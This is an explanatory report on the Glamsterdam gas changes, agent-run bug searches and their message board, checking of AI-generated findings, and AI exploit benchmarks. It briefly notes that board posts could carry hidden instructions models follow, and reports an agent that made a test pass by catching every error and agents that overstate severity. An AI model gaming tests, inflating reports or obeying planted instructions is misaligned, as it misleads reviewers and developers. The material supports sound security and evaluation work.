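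The specification was changing too. The summary of *Glamsterdam Repricings #4, Mar 18, 2026* (2026), a call about the gas proposals, describes client teams struggling to get consistent test results while the rules kept changing. The Ethereum Foundation's *glamsterdam-devnet-6 spec* (2026), for a test network planned for 26 June, added EIP-8038 and EIP-2780 and revised how EIP-8037 returns gas, introducing "source-based refunds". A contract can use returned gas to keep running only if that gas goes into the ordinary budget, so an analysis based on the May rules would have needed another check of where returned gas goes.

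These are good reasons to run the replay late, since it needs working software and a nearly complete set of prices, but weaker reasons to review the refund rule late. A reviewer doesn't need the final price of a storage slot to ask what happens if a failed call gives its caller more gas than before. On the next call in the series, *Glamsterdam Repricings #5, April 1, 2026* (2026), developers were already debating how to refill state gas after failures, and they agreed to discuss the options further before changing the devnet.

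Chiang's criticism is therefore strongest on the security review. Developers could have started examining the consequences of returned gas in April and checked their conclusions against the revised refunds in late June. ChainSecurity's report came more than three months after that revision. The firm's 2019 warning had already shown that contracts may depend on an operation being too expensive to perform, and that searching for ordinary transactions that stop working won't reveal this dependence.

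The delay did less harm than it might have. Developers stopped before the final testnet and before choosing a mainnet date, so they could still change the rules or give contract owners more time. They also had working software and a public testnet for checking suspected faults, neither of which had been available in April. But they didn't know how many contracts were at risk, and finding out would require a search of mainnet code.

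## How the agents' message board was set up and used

The two researchers, one at Ethlabs and one at the Ethereum Foundation, started their searches independently. When they learned in October that they were doing the same thing, they made a GitHub repository the message board for their agents.

In late October, Derek Chiang, the wallet developer who criticised the core developers' timing, wrote on X about the board. Chiang compared the researchers' agents with those in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

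Two people made the board for their own agents. It wasn't an official Ethereum project or a public service on the network. Since it changed none of Ethereum's rules, it needed no EIP and no decision on the All Core Developers calls.

The Defiant's *Ethereum's Coordination Layer* describes Ethlabs as an independent non-profit research lab launched by five former Foundation researchers. Ansgar Dietrichs, who co-wrote EIP-8038, works there. The two organisations therefore have people with similar expertise working on the same upgrade, but no shared manager who would notice when two people start the same job.

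Some duplication is useful because it helps to estimate how many faults everyone has missed. Suppose one researcher's agents had confirmed 20 faults and the other's had confirmed 15, with 10 on both lists. The second search would have found half of the faults on the first list. If it also found half of all faults, there would be about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about 5 would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, since a fault that one language model overlooks is often hard for another to spot.

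This estimate works only while the searches are independent. Once agents can read each other's posts and avoid repeating work, the overlap between their lists no longer shows how much both have missed. The best time to compare lists would have been just before the agents began to share them.

### How a repository works as a message board

A repository is a folder of files with a record of every change, kept by a program called Git. GitHub hosts the shared copy, and each agent works on its own copy. To post, an agent writes to a file, commits the change (which records the author and time), and pushes it to GitHub. If another agent has pushed a change in the meantime, Git rejects the new one until its author fetches the latest version and combines the two.

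That is enough for agents to divide up work without anyone assigning it. Suppose two agents decide to examine the same lending contract, and each adds a claim to a shared list. The first push succeeds and the second fails. The second agent fetches the new list, sees that the first has claimed the contract, and chooses another.

Git only compares text, however. If two agents put their claims in separate files, or describe the same fault in different words, both claims can go through. A board therefore needs a convention for writing posts. It also needs a way to deal with abandoned claims, because an agent that crashes halfway through a contract leaves a post that keeps other agents away from that contract. The recorded time at least shows how old the claim is.

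A repository suits two researchers at different organisations because neither has to control the other's agents. The agents can run on different models, with separate instructions and budgets, as long as they can read and write files. People can also read and correct the posts.

The permanent record has a drawback for security work. A list of contracts that will become vulnerable on a known date would help attackers, so there is a strong reason to keep it private or leave out the contracts' names. Deleting a name later doesn't remove it from the repository's history. If the owners made a private repository public, readers could recover deleted posts unless the owners had rewritten the history first.

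A false report that a contract is safe could stop other agents from examining it. A post could also contain hidden instructions, which language models sometimes follow. These risks are fairly small when all the agents belong to two known researchers, but would be much larger if strangers' agents could post.

### How the Foundation's security team coordinates its agents

*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) gives the closest detailed account of such an arrangement, though it is about different agents. It describes how the Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team runs many agents in parallel against one piece of software. The agents share a repository, where each posts what it will examine before it starts and adds the result afterwards. No central process assigns the work.

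The team took this approach from Anthropic's account of using a group of agents to build a C compiler. One attraction was that the team didn't have to build or maintain a coordinator, so less could go wrong.

Baxevanis published this description in July, about three months before the two researchers set up their board. The researchers may have borrowed from it, but public accounts of their board confirm only its purpose and its use of a shared GitHub repository. The roles and forms described below are the security team's.

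The security team's agents do four kinds of work, including recon, hunting and validation. Recon agents turn a broad target into specific hypotheses. For example, they identify a field that a decoder's code trusts, the property that should hold for it, and what would prove that the property can fail, rather than proposing to audit the whole decoder. Hunting agents each take one hypothesis, trace it through the code and try to trigger the failure. Validation agents recheck candidate findings and remove duplicates, but a person makes the final decision.

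Gap-filling agents, the fourth kind, do part of what a dispatcher would otherwise do. They look at which candidates the team has accepted and rejected, write the next batch of hypotheses, and track which code the search has covered. Without them, agents that choose their own work could keep returning to the most promising code and leave the rest unread. Baxevanis credits Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with helping to shape these stages.

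Each candidate has six fields. The table shows how an agent might fill them in for the hypothetical reward contract described earlier, which can mark a reward as settled without paying the winner.

| Field | What the agent records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The component, and an entry point an attacker can reach | The function for claiming a reward |
| Invariant | The property that must hold | The contract settles a reward only if the winner receives it |
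| Mechanism | The specific way it might break | The payment runs out of gas, but returned gas lets the contract finish |
| Success | An observable result that would prove the fault | The contract shows the reward as settled, and the winner's balance hasn't changed |
| Reproducer | A self-contained test against the real code | A test on a copy of the contract under Glamsterdam's rules |
| Dedup | A key for recognising duplicates | The contract's code and the name of the function |

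The form prevents an agent from submitting only a vague warning that some code "looks risky". It also makes a post useful to an agent that knows nothing about the work behind it, which would matter even more on a board shared between two organisations.

The choice of duplicate key would matter a lot in a search of mainnet, because developers often deploy the same code at many addresses. Agents could report one fault hundreds of times if the key were the address, but would report it only once if the key were the code. Somebody would still need the list of addresses, since each copy may have its own owner, settings and deposits.

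The security team keeps its instructions fairly short. It tells agents which properties matter and what counts as a real finding, but doesn't give them a numbered procedure, because agents tend to keep following steps that have stopped making sense. Baxevanis cites a study of the instruction files that developers put in repositories for agents. It found that extra requirements made agents less successful at their tasks and raised costs by over 20%.

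The security team's agents used this method to find a bug in gossipsub, part of the networking software that consensus clients use to exchange messages. The bug let someone crash a node remotely. It has since been fixed, and the public notice credits the team. This result supports the general method, but the two researchers gave their agents a different task. The security team points many agents at one program to look for any serious fault, while the researchers were looking for one family of faults across many programs. Their task is easier to divide but requires agents to understand what each contract is for.

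### What the search produced

Chiang judged the exercise a success, but there doesn't appear to be a public record of which models the researchers used, how many contracts their agents examined, how many faults they confirmed or what the search cost. It is also unclear whether outsiders could read the board or post on it.

Without those numbers, success could mean several things. The agents may have found vulnerable contracts that nobody else had noticed, which would be the most valuable result. They may have examined many important contracts and found nothing, which would be reassuring if they were good at detecting this kind of fault. Or the board may only have kept two researchers from paying for the same work, which a shared list could do even if most of its candidates were wrong.

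Results from other searches can't fill this gap. ChainSecurity's thirteen examples came from its own work, and Dedaub, another smart-contract security company, also has separate results. Van der Wijden's account of the Hoodi postponement doesn't mention the board. The Ethereum Foundation's August study (2026) flagged contracts by replaying old transactions, which didn't require an agent to interpret the contracts' code. The same contract could appear in several searches, so adding up their results would overstate how many contracts are at risk.

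The Foundation's repository of eight gas assumptions, a guide for people reviewing their own projects, is also separate from the board. EconoTimes reported that the Foundation acknowledged its wider review, which involves several audit firms, won't reach every project. Agents could help with the remaining contracts, particularly older ones whose developers are no longer around to read a guide.

### A second board for shorter slots

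A second board covers EIP-8198, or Quick Slots, a proposal for Hegotá, the upgrade due after Glamsterdam. *EIP-8198* (Beekhuizen, Monnot and Busa, 2026) proposes shortening the slot, the period in which one validator may propose a block, from twelve seconds to ten. The proposal is still a draft, and developers haven't set a date for the change, so this search can begin much earlier in the process than the one for Glamsterdam did.

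Shorter slots would get transactions into blocks sooner. Finality, the point at which a block becomes practically irreversible, would take about 10.7 minutes instead of 13. People who deposit tokens in automated exchanges would also lose less money. Between blocks, the prices on these exchanges fall behind the wider market, and traders profit from the difference at the depositors' expense. Beekhuizen and colleagues note that the losses grow roughly with the square root of the time between blocks:

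√(10/12) ≈ 0.91

The losses would therefore fall by about 9%.

Client developers have written the twelve-second slot into their software in many places. EIP-8198 would replace the fixed number with a schedule of slot lengths, with each new length taking effect at a network upgrade. Nobody yet knows the shortest slot that current clients can handle safely, so developers would run tests before settling on ten seconds. If ten seconds proved too short, they could keep twelve and still adopt the schedule, which would make a later reduction easier.

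The EIP also adjusts several of Ethereum's rules to keep their effect per hour about the same. Validators earn rewards once per epoch, a group of 32 slots. Epochs would be shorter, so each reward would fall to five-sixths of its current size. The penalty for validators that stay offline while the network cannot finalise blocks grows with the square of the number of epochs, so it would be multiplied by (5/6)², or 25/36.

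Transaction fees need a similar correction. Ethereum sets a minimum price for gas, called the base fee, and changes it after each block according to how full that block was. At present, the largest change is one-eighth, or 12.5%. With more blocks per hour and no correction, fees would respond to congestion 20% faster. For slots of *s* seconds, up to twelve, the EIP instead sets the largest change at:

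*s*/96

This gives 12/96, or 12.5%, for a twelve-second slot and 10/96, or about 10.4%, for a ten-second one.

Validators would have to adjust the block gas limit themselves. To keep gas per second the same, they would lower a limit of 200 million to about 167 million. If they failed to coordinate, the network could temporarily process up to 20% more gas per second than intended.

#### Contracts that count blocks

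None of these corrections apply to contracts that measure time by counting blocks. A vote that stays open for 50,400 blocks currently lasts a week, but with ten-second slots it would close after five days and 20 hours. A lending contract that charges interest per block would process about 3.15 million blocks a year instead of 2.63 million, so a rate intended to produce 5% a year would produce about 6%, before compounding. Contracts that use the block's timestamp would be unaffected.

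The same problem applies to withdrawal waiting periods, token release schedules, and limits on how much a contract may pay out per block. Some contracts average a price over a fixed number of blocks to reduce the effect of sudden price movements. That average would cover less time, so a brief movement would affect it more.

Some contracts also rely on records that Ethereum keeps of its own recent history. One system contract stores beacon roots, short fingerprints of consensus-layer blocks that other contracts can use to check facts about validators. It has room for 8,191 roots, which cover about 27.3 hours at twelve seconds each. At ten seconds they would cover only 22.8 hours, too short for a contract that expects at least a day of history.

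The transition would also cause about a third of the last 8,191 roots from before the upgrade to be overwritten early. The system contract stores each root at a position given by the remainder when the block's timestamp is divided by 8,191, so a new root replaces any older one with the same remainder. When every gap between timestamps is twelve seconds, this first happens after 12 × 8,191 seconds, or 27.3 hours. Across the change to ten seconds, it can happen after only 2 × 8,191 seconds, or about 4.6 hours. A contract that requested one of the overwritten roots would get an error, not the wrong root.

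Unlike Glamsterdam's gas problem, these effects can occur without an attacker. A vote would close early because blocks arrived faster. Replaying old transactions one at a time would still be a poor test, because each transaction runs within a single block and the change is in the time between blocks.

An agent can fairly easily tell whether a contract reads the block number, but it has much more difficulty telling whether a faster count would do any harm. One contract may use the number to measure a waiting period, while another uses it only to stop someone from acting twice in the same block, which works with slots of any length. Even a payment per block isn't necessarily a fault, since the developers may have promised users a fixed number of tokens per block rather than an annual rate. An agent would have to look for that promise in the documentation as well as the code, and the developers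 might still have to clarify what they meant.

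## How agents' reports are checked, and how often they hold up

An agent can write a convincing report of a fault that doesn't exist, complete with a severity rating and a test that seems to prove it. Anyone who believes too many of these reports will waste contract developers' time. But if they dismiss a report of a real fault, the contract may still be vulnerable when mainnet upgrades.

In July 2026, Baxevanis gave the fullest public account of how to tell them apart. It describes how the Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team checks reports from its own agents, which examine node software, cryptographic code and some contracts. It doesn't set rules for the two researchers' message board.

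### From candidate to finding

The team's recon and gap-filling agents choose what to examine, hunting agents produce candidates, and validation agents recheck them. A candidate becomes a finding only when someone who didn't write its reproducer, a self-contained test, runs it and triggers the failure in the real code.

A test may work only because of a quirk of the machine where the agent wrote it, so the team builds and runs everything in one standard environment. The team also records what produced each test, what information the agent had, and which version of the code the test ran against, so that someone can repeat it months later.

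Such records would be useful for Glamsterdam, because in June developers revised EIP-8037's rules for returning gas. A test that exposed a fault under the May rules might find nothing under the final ones, and without a record of the version tested, it would be hard to tell why.

Running the same transaction under the old and new rules also helps when checking a report about a contract. The hypothetical reward contract, for example, can mark a reward as settled without paying the winner. If it does this under both sets of rules, it has an ordinary bug that attackers can already exploit. Glamsterdam is the cause only if the old rules undo the transaction and the new ones let it finish.

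The Ethereum Foundation's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of faults in Ethereum's own software, also requires a reproducible demonstration. In its guidance for AI agents, the Foundation rejects reports whose only evidence is a unit test, which runs a small piece of code by itself, because such a test leaves out the other defences a real node has. The only contract the bounty covers is the one that holds validators' deposits.

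### Tests that succeed for the wrong reason

Even a reproducer that runs may prove nothing. Baxevanis describes three mistakes that agents make over and over.

Some reports describe crashes that can't happen on a real node because they occur only in debug builds, which are versions of a program with extra checks to help developers find errors. For example, an agent may find that a number can grow too large and crash the debug build. The version that people use lacks that check, so the number wraps around and the program continues.

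In other cases, the agent builds a value by hand and passes it straight to a function deep inside the program. The function fails, but every route open to an attacker would have rejected the value before it reached the function. With a contract, the equivalent would be editing the stored data in a test copy into a combination that no series of transactions could produce. To prevent this, the bounty rules require test data derived from mainnet. They give a network with no validators as an example of an impossible state.

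The remaining mistake occurs in formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that code has some property. An agent may correctly prove a useless property. For example, it could prove that a contract's balance stays the same whenever a payment both succeeds and fails. No payment does both, so the statement is true of every contract, including one that loses its users' money.

People write worthless tests too, but agents produce them as quickly and confidently as good ones, so the team automates the check instead of relying on agents to catch their own mistakes. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the AI security company XBOW, has reached the same conclusion. XBOW's tool reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt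 attributes this to verifying findings with conventional programs, whose results don't depend on a language model.

### Who could trigger the fault, and at what cost

A candidate with a sound reproducer still has to pass two checks. The team asks whether a real attacker could trigger the fault under normal settings, then compares the cost of the attack with the damage it would do to the network.

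*Trust No Single Witness*, Shastry's slides for a talk about the team's work, gives an example of a real fault that failed the second check. Somebody reported that a single computer could overload a node, and the team confirmed it. But the attacker had to do about as much work as the victim, so the team rejected the report as out of scope.

Gas griefing can be much cheaper for the attacker, who pays one transaction fee to leave the call in the reward contract with too little gas. The winner may then permanently lose a reward of any size. This is an attack only if someone other than the winner can submit the claim. If only the winner can, they might still lose the reward by accident, but nobody else can choose the gas limit.

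The team also compares each candidate with a list of faults it already knows about, has fixed or has rejected. Without the list, agents keep finding and reporting the same closed issue.

Agents tend to exaggerate a fault's severity when their written account of it sounds dramatic. For bounty reports, Shastry describes a separate group of agents that rate the fault on the Foundation's severity scale and run the reporter's demonstration in a sandbox, an isolated machine with no network connection. If the evidence is unclear, these agents must answer "unsure". Reviewers can then compare the reporter's rating, the agents' rating and an estimate of how much of the network uses the affected software.

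People on the security team then decide which candidates are real, which duplicate a known fault, and what to disclose and when.

The team's public example is CVE-2026-34219, the remote crash in gossipsub, the networking code its agents examined. The crash could take a validator offline until its operator restarted it, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a real validator bug*. It affected the version written in Rust, and developers fixed it in release 0.49.4. The public notice, OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026), lists its severity as 5.9 out of 10 (medium) under version 3 of the standard scale and 8.2 (high) under version 4.

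An outside researcher had already reported a related fault through the Foundation's bounty. Developers fixed it in release 0.49.3, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33040* (2026), but the fix didn't cover the fault that the security team reported. One confirmed bug is often a good clue to others. In the slides, Shastry recommends checking all the other clients for a mistake found in one.

### Faults that take several steps

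Baxevanis warns that agents are bad at finding faults where each step is valid but the order causes harm. For example, a lending contract may correctly allow deposits, loans and withdrawals, but one sequence of them could leave it owing more than it holds. An agent that examines each function separately may miss this.

The security team gets better results by having agents suggest sequences of steps for a stateful test harness to run. The harness is a program that carries the stored data from each step into the next and checks whether the required property still holds. The agents help narrow down the huge number of possible sequences, and running them in the harness shows what actually happens. Baxevanis writes that agents miss the most expensive bugs without the harness.

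Some Glamsterdam faults fit into one short transaction, as in the reward example, but others depend on earlier steps. For example, one call may fill a storage slot and a later call may clear it, which returns enough gas to disrupt a contract that measures the gas used by the later call. Each call can look harmless when an agent reads it separately.

The team also compares Ethereum clients with one another, but this is unlikely to catch any of these faults. Every night, it runs generated tests on about 80 copies of the client software and compares the results. In July 2025, this exposed an error in one client about 12 hours after developers introduced it, and they fixed it within two days. But the comparison flags a problem only when clients' results differ. When Glamsterdam breaks a contract, every client can apply the new rules correctly and produce the same harmful result.

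An agent's performance on a given codebase is hard to predict. Baxevanis cites tests by Stanislav Fort in which a model could work out a complete attack on one codebase but fail to follow basic data flow in another. Finding a real fault in one contract is therefore weak evidence that an agent is right about the next.

### How many reports are right

Most of the security team's candidates are wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Baxevanis doesn't publish the acceptance rates, saying they would reveal more about the code being examined than about the method. Almost no candidates survive in mature, heavily audited code. More survive in less familiar code and in formally verified code, where the proof may cover a model of the program that people only assume matches the deployed version.

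That is a good reason not to compare rates between projects. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the team rejects two candidates for every real fault or two hundred, and a search takes far more work if it's two hundred.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* gives figures for a search of ordinary software. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran an agent on more than 100 popular packages for the programming language Python. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that should always hold, and wrote tests that checked them on many generated inputs. For a sorting function, one property is that a larger number never comes before a smaller one.

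The agent also had to reconsider its own tests. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this and removed the extra code. The test then failed and exposed a real bug.

The search produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% valid, though only 32% were both valid and worth sending to the package's maintainers. They then wrote a 15-point scale to rank reports and had a model apply it to all 984. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were also worth sending.

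Ranking reports by score is a good way to find some real bugs quickly. Using the scores to discard reports is riskier, especially in a search of mainnet, where a low-scoring report might concern a contract with large deposits. Reviewers could instead use the scores to decide what to read first.

In an early test, Maaz and colleagues sent five bug reports to maintainers to see whether they would agree. One report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had found that it returned dates that weren't Sundays, but the maintainers explained that the function intentionally used a different calendar. The agent couldn't tell from the code whether the behavior was intended, and the same problem can arise with contracts.

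More recent results are better. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in 2026 to selected users, produced 23,019 candidate faults in open-source software, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Reviewers checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating, so the model had overstated the severity of about three in ten of the real faults.

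The improvement over 56% isn't entirely due to the newer model, because the reviewers looked only at reports with the highest severity ratings. The 1,752 reports were also less than a tenth of all the candidates. Even when most of an agent's reports are right, people can take a long time to confirm them.

### Tests on smart contracts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study of how well agents could attack smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave agents an hour to attack each one on a simulated blockchain. An agent succeeded if it made a profit of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. For 207 of the contracts, or 51%, at least one of the ten models succeeded.

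The models' training data may have included accounts of some of these attacks, so the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after that data ended. Three of the models together succeeded on 19 of these 34 contracts (56%). The total of 34 comes from CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days*.

The researchers also had two models examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known faults. Both models found two vulnerable contracts. Checking the whole set once with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. Four days after the agents discovered one of the faults, a real attacker exploited it. The researchers had found no way to contact the developer.

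With so few faults among so many contracts, even a careful agent could produce mostly false reports. An agent that found both vulnerable contracts but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would make about 28 false reports and two real ones. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only attacks that made a profit in the simulation.

An attacker may not profit from gas griefing, so a test that checks only for profit can miss it. The test has to check for the harm, such as a reward marked as settled that never reached the winner. To write such a test, an agent must understand what the contract was supposed to do.

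#### Finding faults and exploiting them

*Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm. It uses faults from 40 audits, most of them public competitions to find bugs in smart contracts. Agents have to find the faults, repair them, or exploit them on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation at launch, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier.

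Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the finding and exploitation tests in March with more combinations of models and tools. They also added 22 real attacks that happened after all the tested models had been trained. The table compares their results with the launch scores in Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, which differ slightly from those in OpenAI's announcement.

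| Test | Task | Faults | Best result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EVMbench at launch | Find faults | 120 | 45.6% |
| EVMbench at launch | Repair faults | 45 | 41.5% |
| EVMbench at launch | Exploit faults | 24 | 72.2% |
| Peng and colleagues, same faults | Find faults | 120 | 47.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, new attacks | Find faults | 22 | 65% |
| Peng and colleagues, new attacks | Exploit faults | 22 | 0% |

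Even the best agents missed more than half of the faults in the original set. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem, although the task was to audit all the code. That would be a serious weakness in a search of mainnet, where a contract may have several faults.

The new attacks were easier to detect, perhaps because each involved a single fault and nearly every agent recognised six of them as familiar types. But no agent turned its understanding of a fault into a profitable attack in 110 attempts.

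This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose agents succeeded on more than half of recent cases. But their agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, while agents in the later test had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The earlier study also combined the successes of several models. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

The failed attacks show a drawback of requiring a reproducer. An agent may correctly identify a fault but be unable to write a working test, especially if the test needs a complicated starting position, so rejecting every such candidate would discard some real faults. For a contract that holds a lot of money, it could be worth having a person try to complete the test.

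#### What the scores leave out

Fault-finding scores measure recall, the share of known faults that an agent reports. False alarms don't lower the score, so an agent could raise it by reporting almost everything as suspicious. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably tell whether additional reports are mistakes or real faults that human auditors missed.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reviewed the newest part of the collection and found that attackers couldn't exploit at least four of the faults listed as serious. One supposed attack relied on a number wrapping around when it fell below zero, but the contract's version of Solidity aborts the transaction instead. An agent that correctly dismissed this fault would lose marks.

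OpenZeppelin also pointed out that models had probably seen many of the older audit reports in training. The benchmark blocks internet access during the test, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned. The 22 new attacks are better evidence in this respect, though they are a small sample.

All these results come from models released by February 2026. Mythos Preview was much better at writing attacks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the improvement a "step-change". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also found a large jump in its combined measure of performance on cybersecurity tests. The figures of 47.5% and zero therefore probably understate what agents could do by October, when the two researchers set up their board.

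### Predicting what a rule change will break

The faults in these benchmarks exist under Ethereum's current rules. But a contract that Glamsterdam would break may work perfectly today, so an agent has to compare how the code behaves under the old and new rules. Its training data probably contains years of text about the old gas costs and little about the new ones. If nobody gives it the current Glamsterdam specification, its reasoning may be sound but based on the wrong gas costs.

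The starting data also matters more under Glamsterdam, because filling an empty storage slot takes about nine times as much gas as changing a used one. The same call could therefore succeed on a copy of mainnet and fail on a new deployment, or the other way round. EVMbench mostly uses a clean private blockchain without mainnet's accumulated data.

Past exploits are also a biased sample of faults, because attackers usually choose contracts they can make money from, and griefing may harm others without earning the attacker anything. EVMbench excludes behaviour that depends on precise timing, so it would be a weak guide to the contracts affected by the proposal for shorter slots.

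However, agents searching for Glamsterdam faults know roughly what to look for. Peng and colleagues note that hints from people raised one agent's exploitation score in EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%. ChainSecurity's description of how returned gas can make a failure permanent could serve as a similar hint. Cloudflare, whose work influenced the security team's method, also found that a narrow search worked better than broad scanning. Agents might therefore find a larger share of the Glamsterdam faults than of the mixed collection in EVMbench.

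A more relevant test would use contracts that people have already checked against the new rules. The Monad Foundation, which supports another blockchain, tested its own system on bounty reports that people had confirmed, according to its *Monad Bugfinder*. Ethereum researchers could similarly mix ChainSecurity's thirteen examples, if they had access to them, with contracts that experts had found to be safe, then count the missed faults and false alarms. With only thirteen faulty contracts, each miss would lower the detection score by almost eight percentage points, so the result would be approximate.

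### The growing number of reports

Agents have made bug reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check them. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne received more submissions in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, 130% more than a year earlier. The surge began in February. Projects with public code receive many duplicates because several people run AI tools on the same files.

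Blockchain companies have seen even steeper increases. Cosmos Labs, which develops software for a different group of blockchains, reported a 900% rise in submissions, to between 20 and 50 a day. Both valid and invalid reports increased, according to Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (2026). A senior engineer at the software company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, Cosmos Labs would need 10 to 50 hours of skilled work a day to assess its submissions.

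The Ethereum Foundation now warns that replies may take up to a week because AI submissions have increased. Its largest reward is $1 million, so even a one-in-100,000 chance of winning it would be worth $10 on average. Someone with a tool that writes reports almost for free could profit from sending many bad ones. To discourage this, the Foundation makes each reporter destroy a small amount of ETH, which it doesn't refund even if the report is valid.

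Agents can also help check reports. At HackerOne, they handle almost half of all reports, closing obvious spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. Lee writes that they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. If the reporter comments on an automatic rejection, a person reviews it. HackerOne has also added staff and requires reporters to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty. In October, it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, and Lee says that the proportion of useful reports is rising.

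Cointelegraph reported in November 2026 that the Ethereum Foundation had doubled its security team. The Foundation has described its Protocol Security team as having about ten people, and even twice that number would be small for the amount of code involved. The expansion stands out because the Foundation had recently cut its total workforce by 20%, as The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* noted in July 2026.

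Many contract projects have far fewer people to do this work. If a contract's developers have left, whoever runs the search may also have to reproduce the fault, work out what the contract was supposed to do and find out who could still be harmed.

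## How contract owners were warned and why the gas rules were kept

A confirmed fault remains a risk until the contract's owner repairs it or core developers change the upgrade. In November 2026, core developers had to decide how far they could rely on owners to make repairs, so they needed a rough idea of how many contracts were at risk.

### How many contracts are at risk

Marius van der Wijden estimated on 16 November that EIP-8037 and EIP-8038 could break 10,000 to 15,000 of the roughly 90 million contracts on Ethereum, and he put the money at risk in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was speaking in a public question-and-answer session that core developers had arranged to discuss the security audits.

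Several news sites have since repeated these figures, but all of them seem to rely on what he said on that call. Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, reported his comments the next day. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade Risks Breaking 15K Apps* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of Decrypt's article. CoinLab's *Glamsterdam could affect up to 15,000 Ethereum contracts* (2026) describes the count of contracts as an upper estimate.

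The figure of about 200 classes of contract comes instead from audits by ChainSecurity and Dedaub, which the Ethereum Foundation had asked to review the two EIPs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026) describes the audits as AI-assisted and the effects as possible, while Basis Desk writes that the 200 classes would break. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, mentions roughly 200 issues, reportedly none of them critical. All three probably describe the same results, although one class of contracts can have more than one issue.

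The numbers give very different impressions of the damage. As a share of all contracts, the upper estimate is tiny:

15,000 / 90,000,000 ≈ 0.017%

That is one contract in 6,000. But the 90 million include abandoned contracts and huge numbers of copies, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much of Ethereum's everyday activity is at risk. An exchange contract with thousands of daily users counts the same as an experiment that somebody deployed once and forgot.

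The number of classes is a better guide to the work. A class is presumably a group of contracts that share the same code or design. With 10,000 to 15,000 contracts in 200 classes, the average class has 50 to 75 contracts. Reviewers can analyse each class once, and one repair may suit every contract in it, but somebody still has to contact each owner.

The amount of money exposed is the most reassuring figure. If it were $300,000, the average across 15,000 contracts would be $20, though a few contracts probably hold most of it. But according to Basis Desk, the figure covers contracts that their owners haven't upgraded, so it may leave out money in projects that are expected to finish their repairs in time. It also leaves out the harm that contracts can do without holding any money. For example, a relay that passes on other people's instructions may hold nothing, but a user could lose a lot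 if the relay marks an important instruction as used without carrying it out.

Suppose developers had deployed the hypothetical reward contract from earlier sections at 60 addresses, and one copy held $100,000 while the rest held nothing. That would count as 60 contracts and one class, with $100,000 exposed. If the owner repaired the copy holding the money, the exposure would fall to zero, but the other 59 copies would still be faulty, and any of them could receive a deposit the next day.

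These figures also depend on what the reviewers looked at. ChainSecurity had published thirteen examples in October, and the jump to 200 classes a month later mostly reflects a wider search. The later audits also counted a different mix of problems, and focused mainly on higher gas costs, which usually make a transaction fail visibly. In October, ChainSecurity had warned about gas that returns after a failed call and lets a contract record a false result. No published breakdown shows how many of the 200 classes have this more dangerous fault.

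### Warning owners before the fault exists

In responsible disclosure, a researcher tells a project privately about a fault and publishes the details only after giving it time to fix the fault. An attacker may find and exploit an ordinary bug during that time, but attackers can't exploit a fault that depends on Glamsterdam until the fork, which core developers can postpone to give contract owners more time.

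The Foundation had begun contacting the most affected projects by 24 August. On the November call, van der Wijden said that reorganisations and budget cuts at the Foundation had delayed its planned public outreach. Public outreach is the main way to reach owners the Foundation doesn't contact directly, including those whose contracts looked fine in the August replay.

If mainnet upgrades in mid-January, a project that heard in August will have had almost five months to prepare, and one that learned of its fault from the November audits will have had about two. Two months is enough for a small change to well-maintained code, but it is less time than it sounds, because the developers have to write the repair, get it reviewed, test it under the new rules on Sepolia and then switch the contract over. Many projects also require a vote of their token holders before an upgrade, followed by a waiting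 period so that users who dislike the change can leave. These rules, which protect users from dishonest developers, also delay repairs.

#### When nobody can change the code

Owners of unchangeable contracts have fewer options. If a higher gas limit isn't enough, they can deploy a corrected contract and ask users to move their deposits. Some contracts have a pause function, which the owner could use to block new deposits while users withdraw.

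Developers could also put a new contract in front of the old one to check that each call carries enough gas before passing it on. This would protect people who send too little gas by mistake. But an attacker could still call the old contract directly, unless its code accepts calls only from particular addresses.

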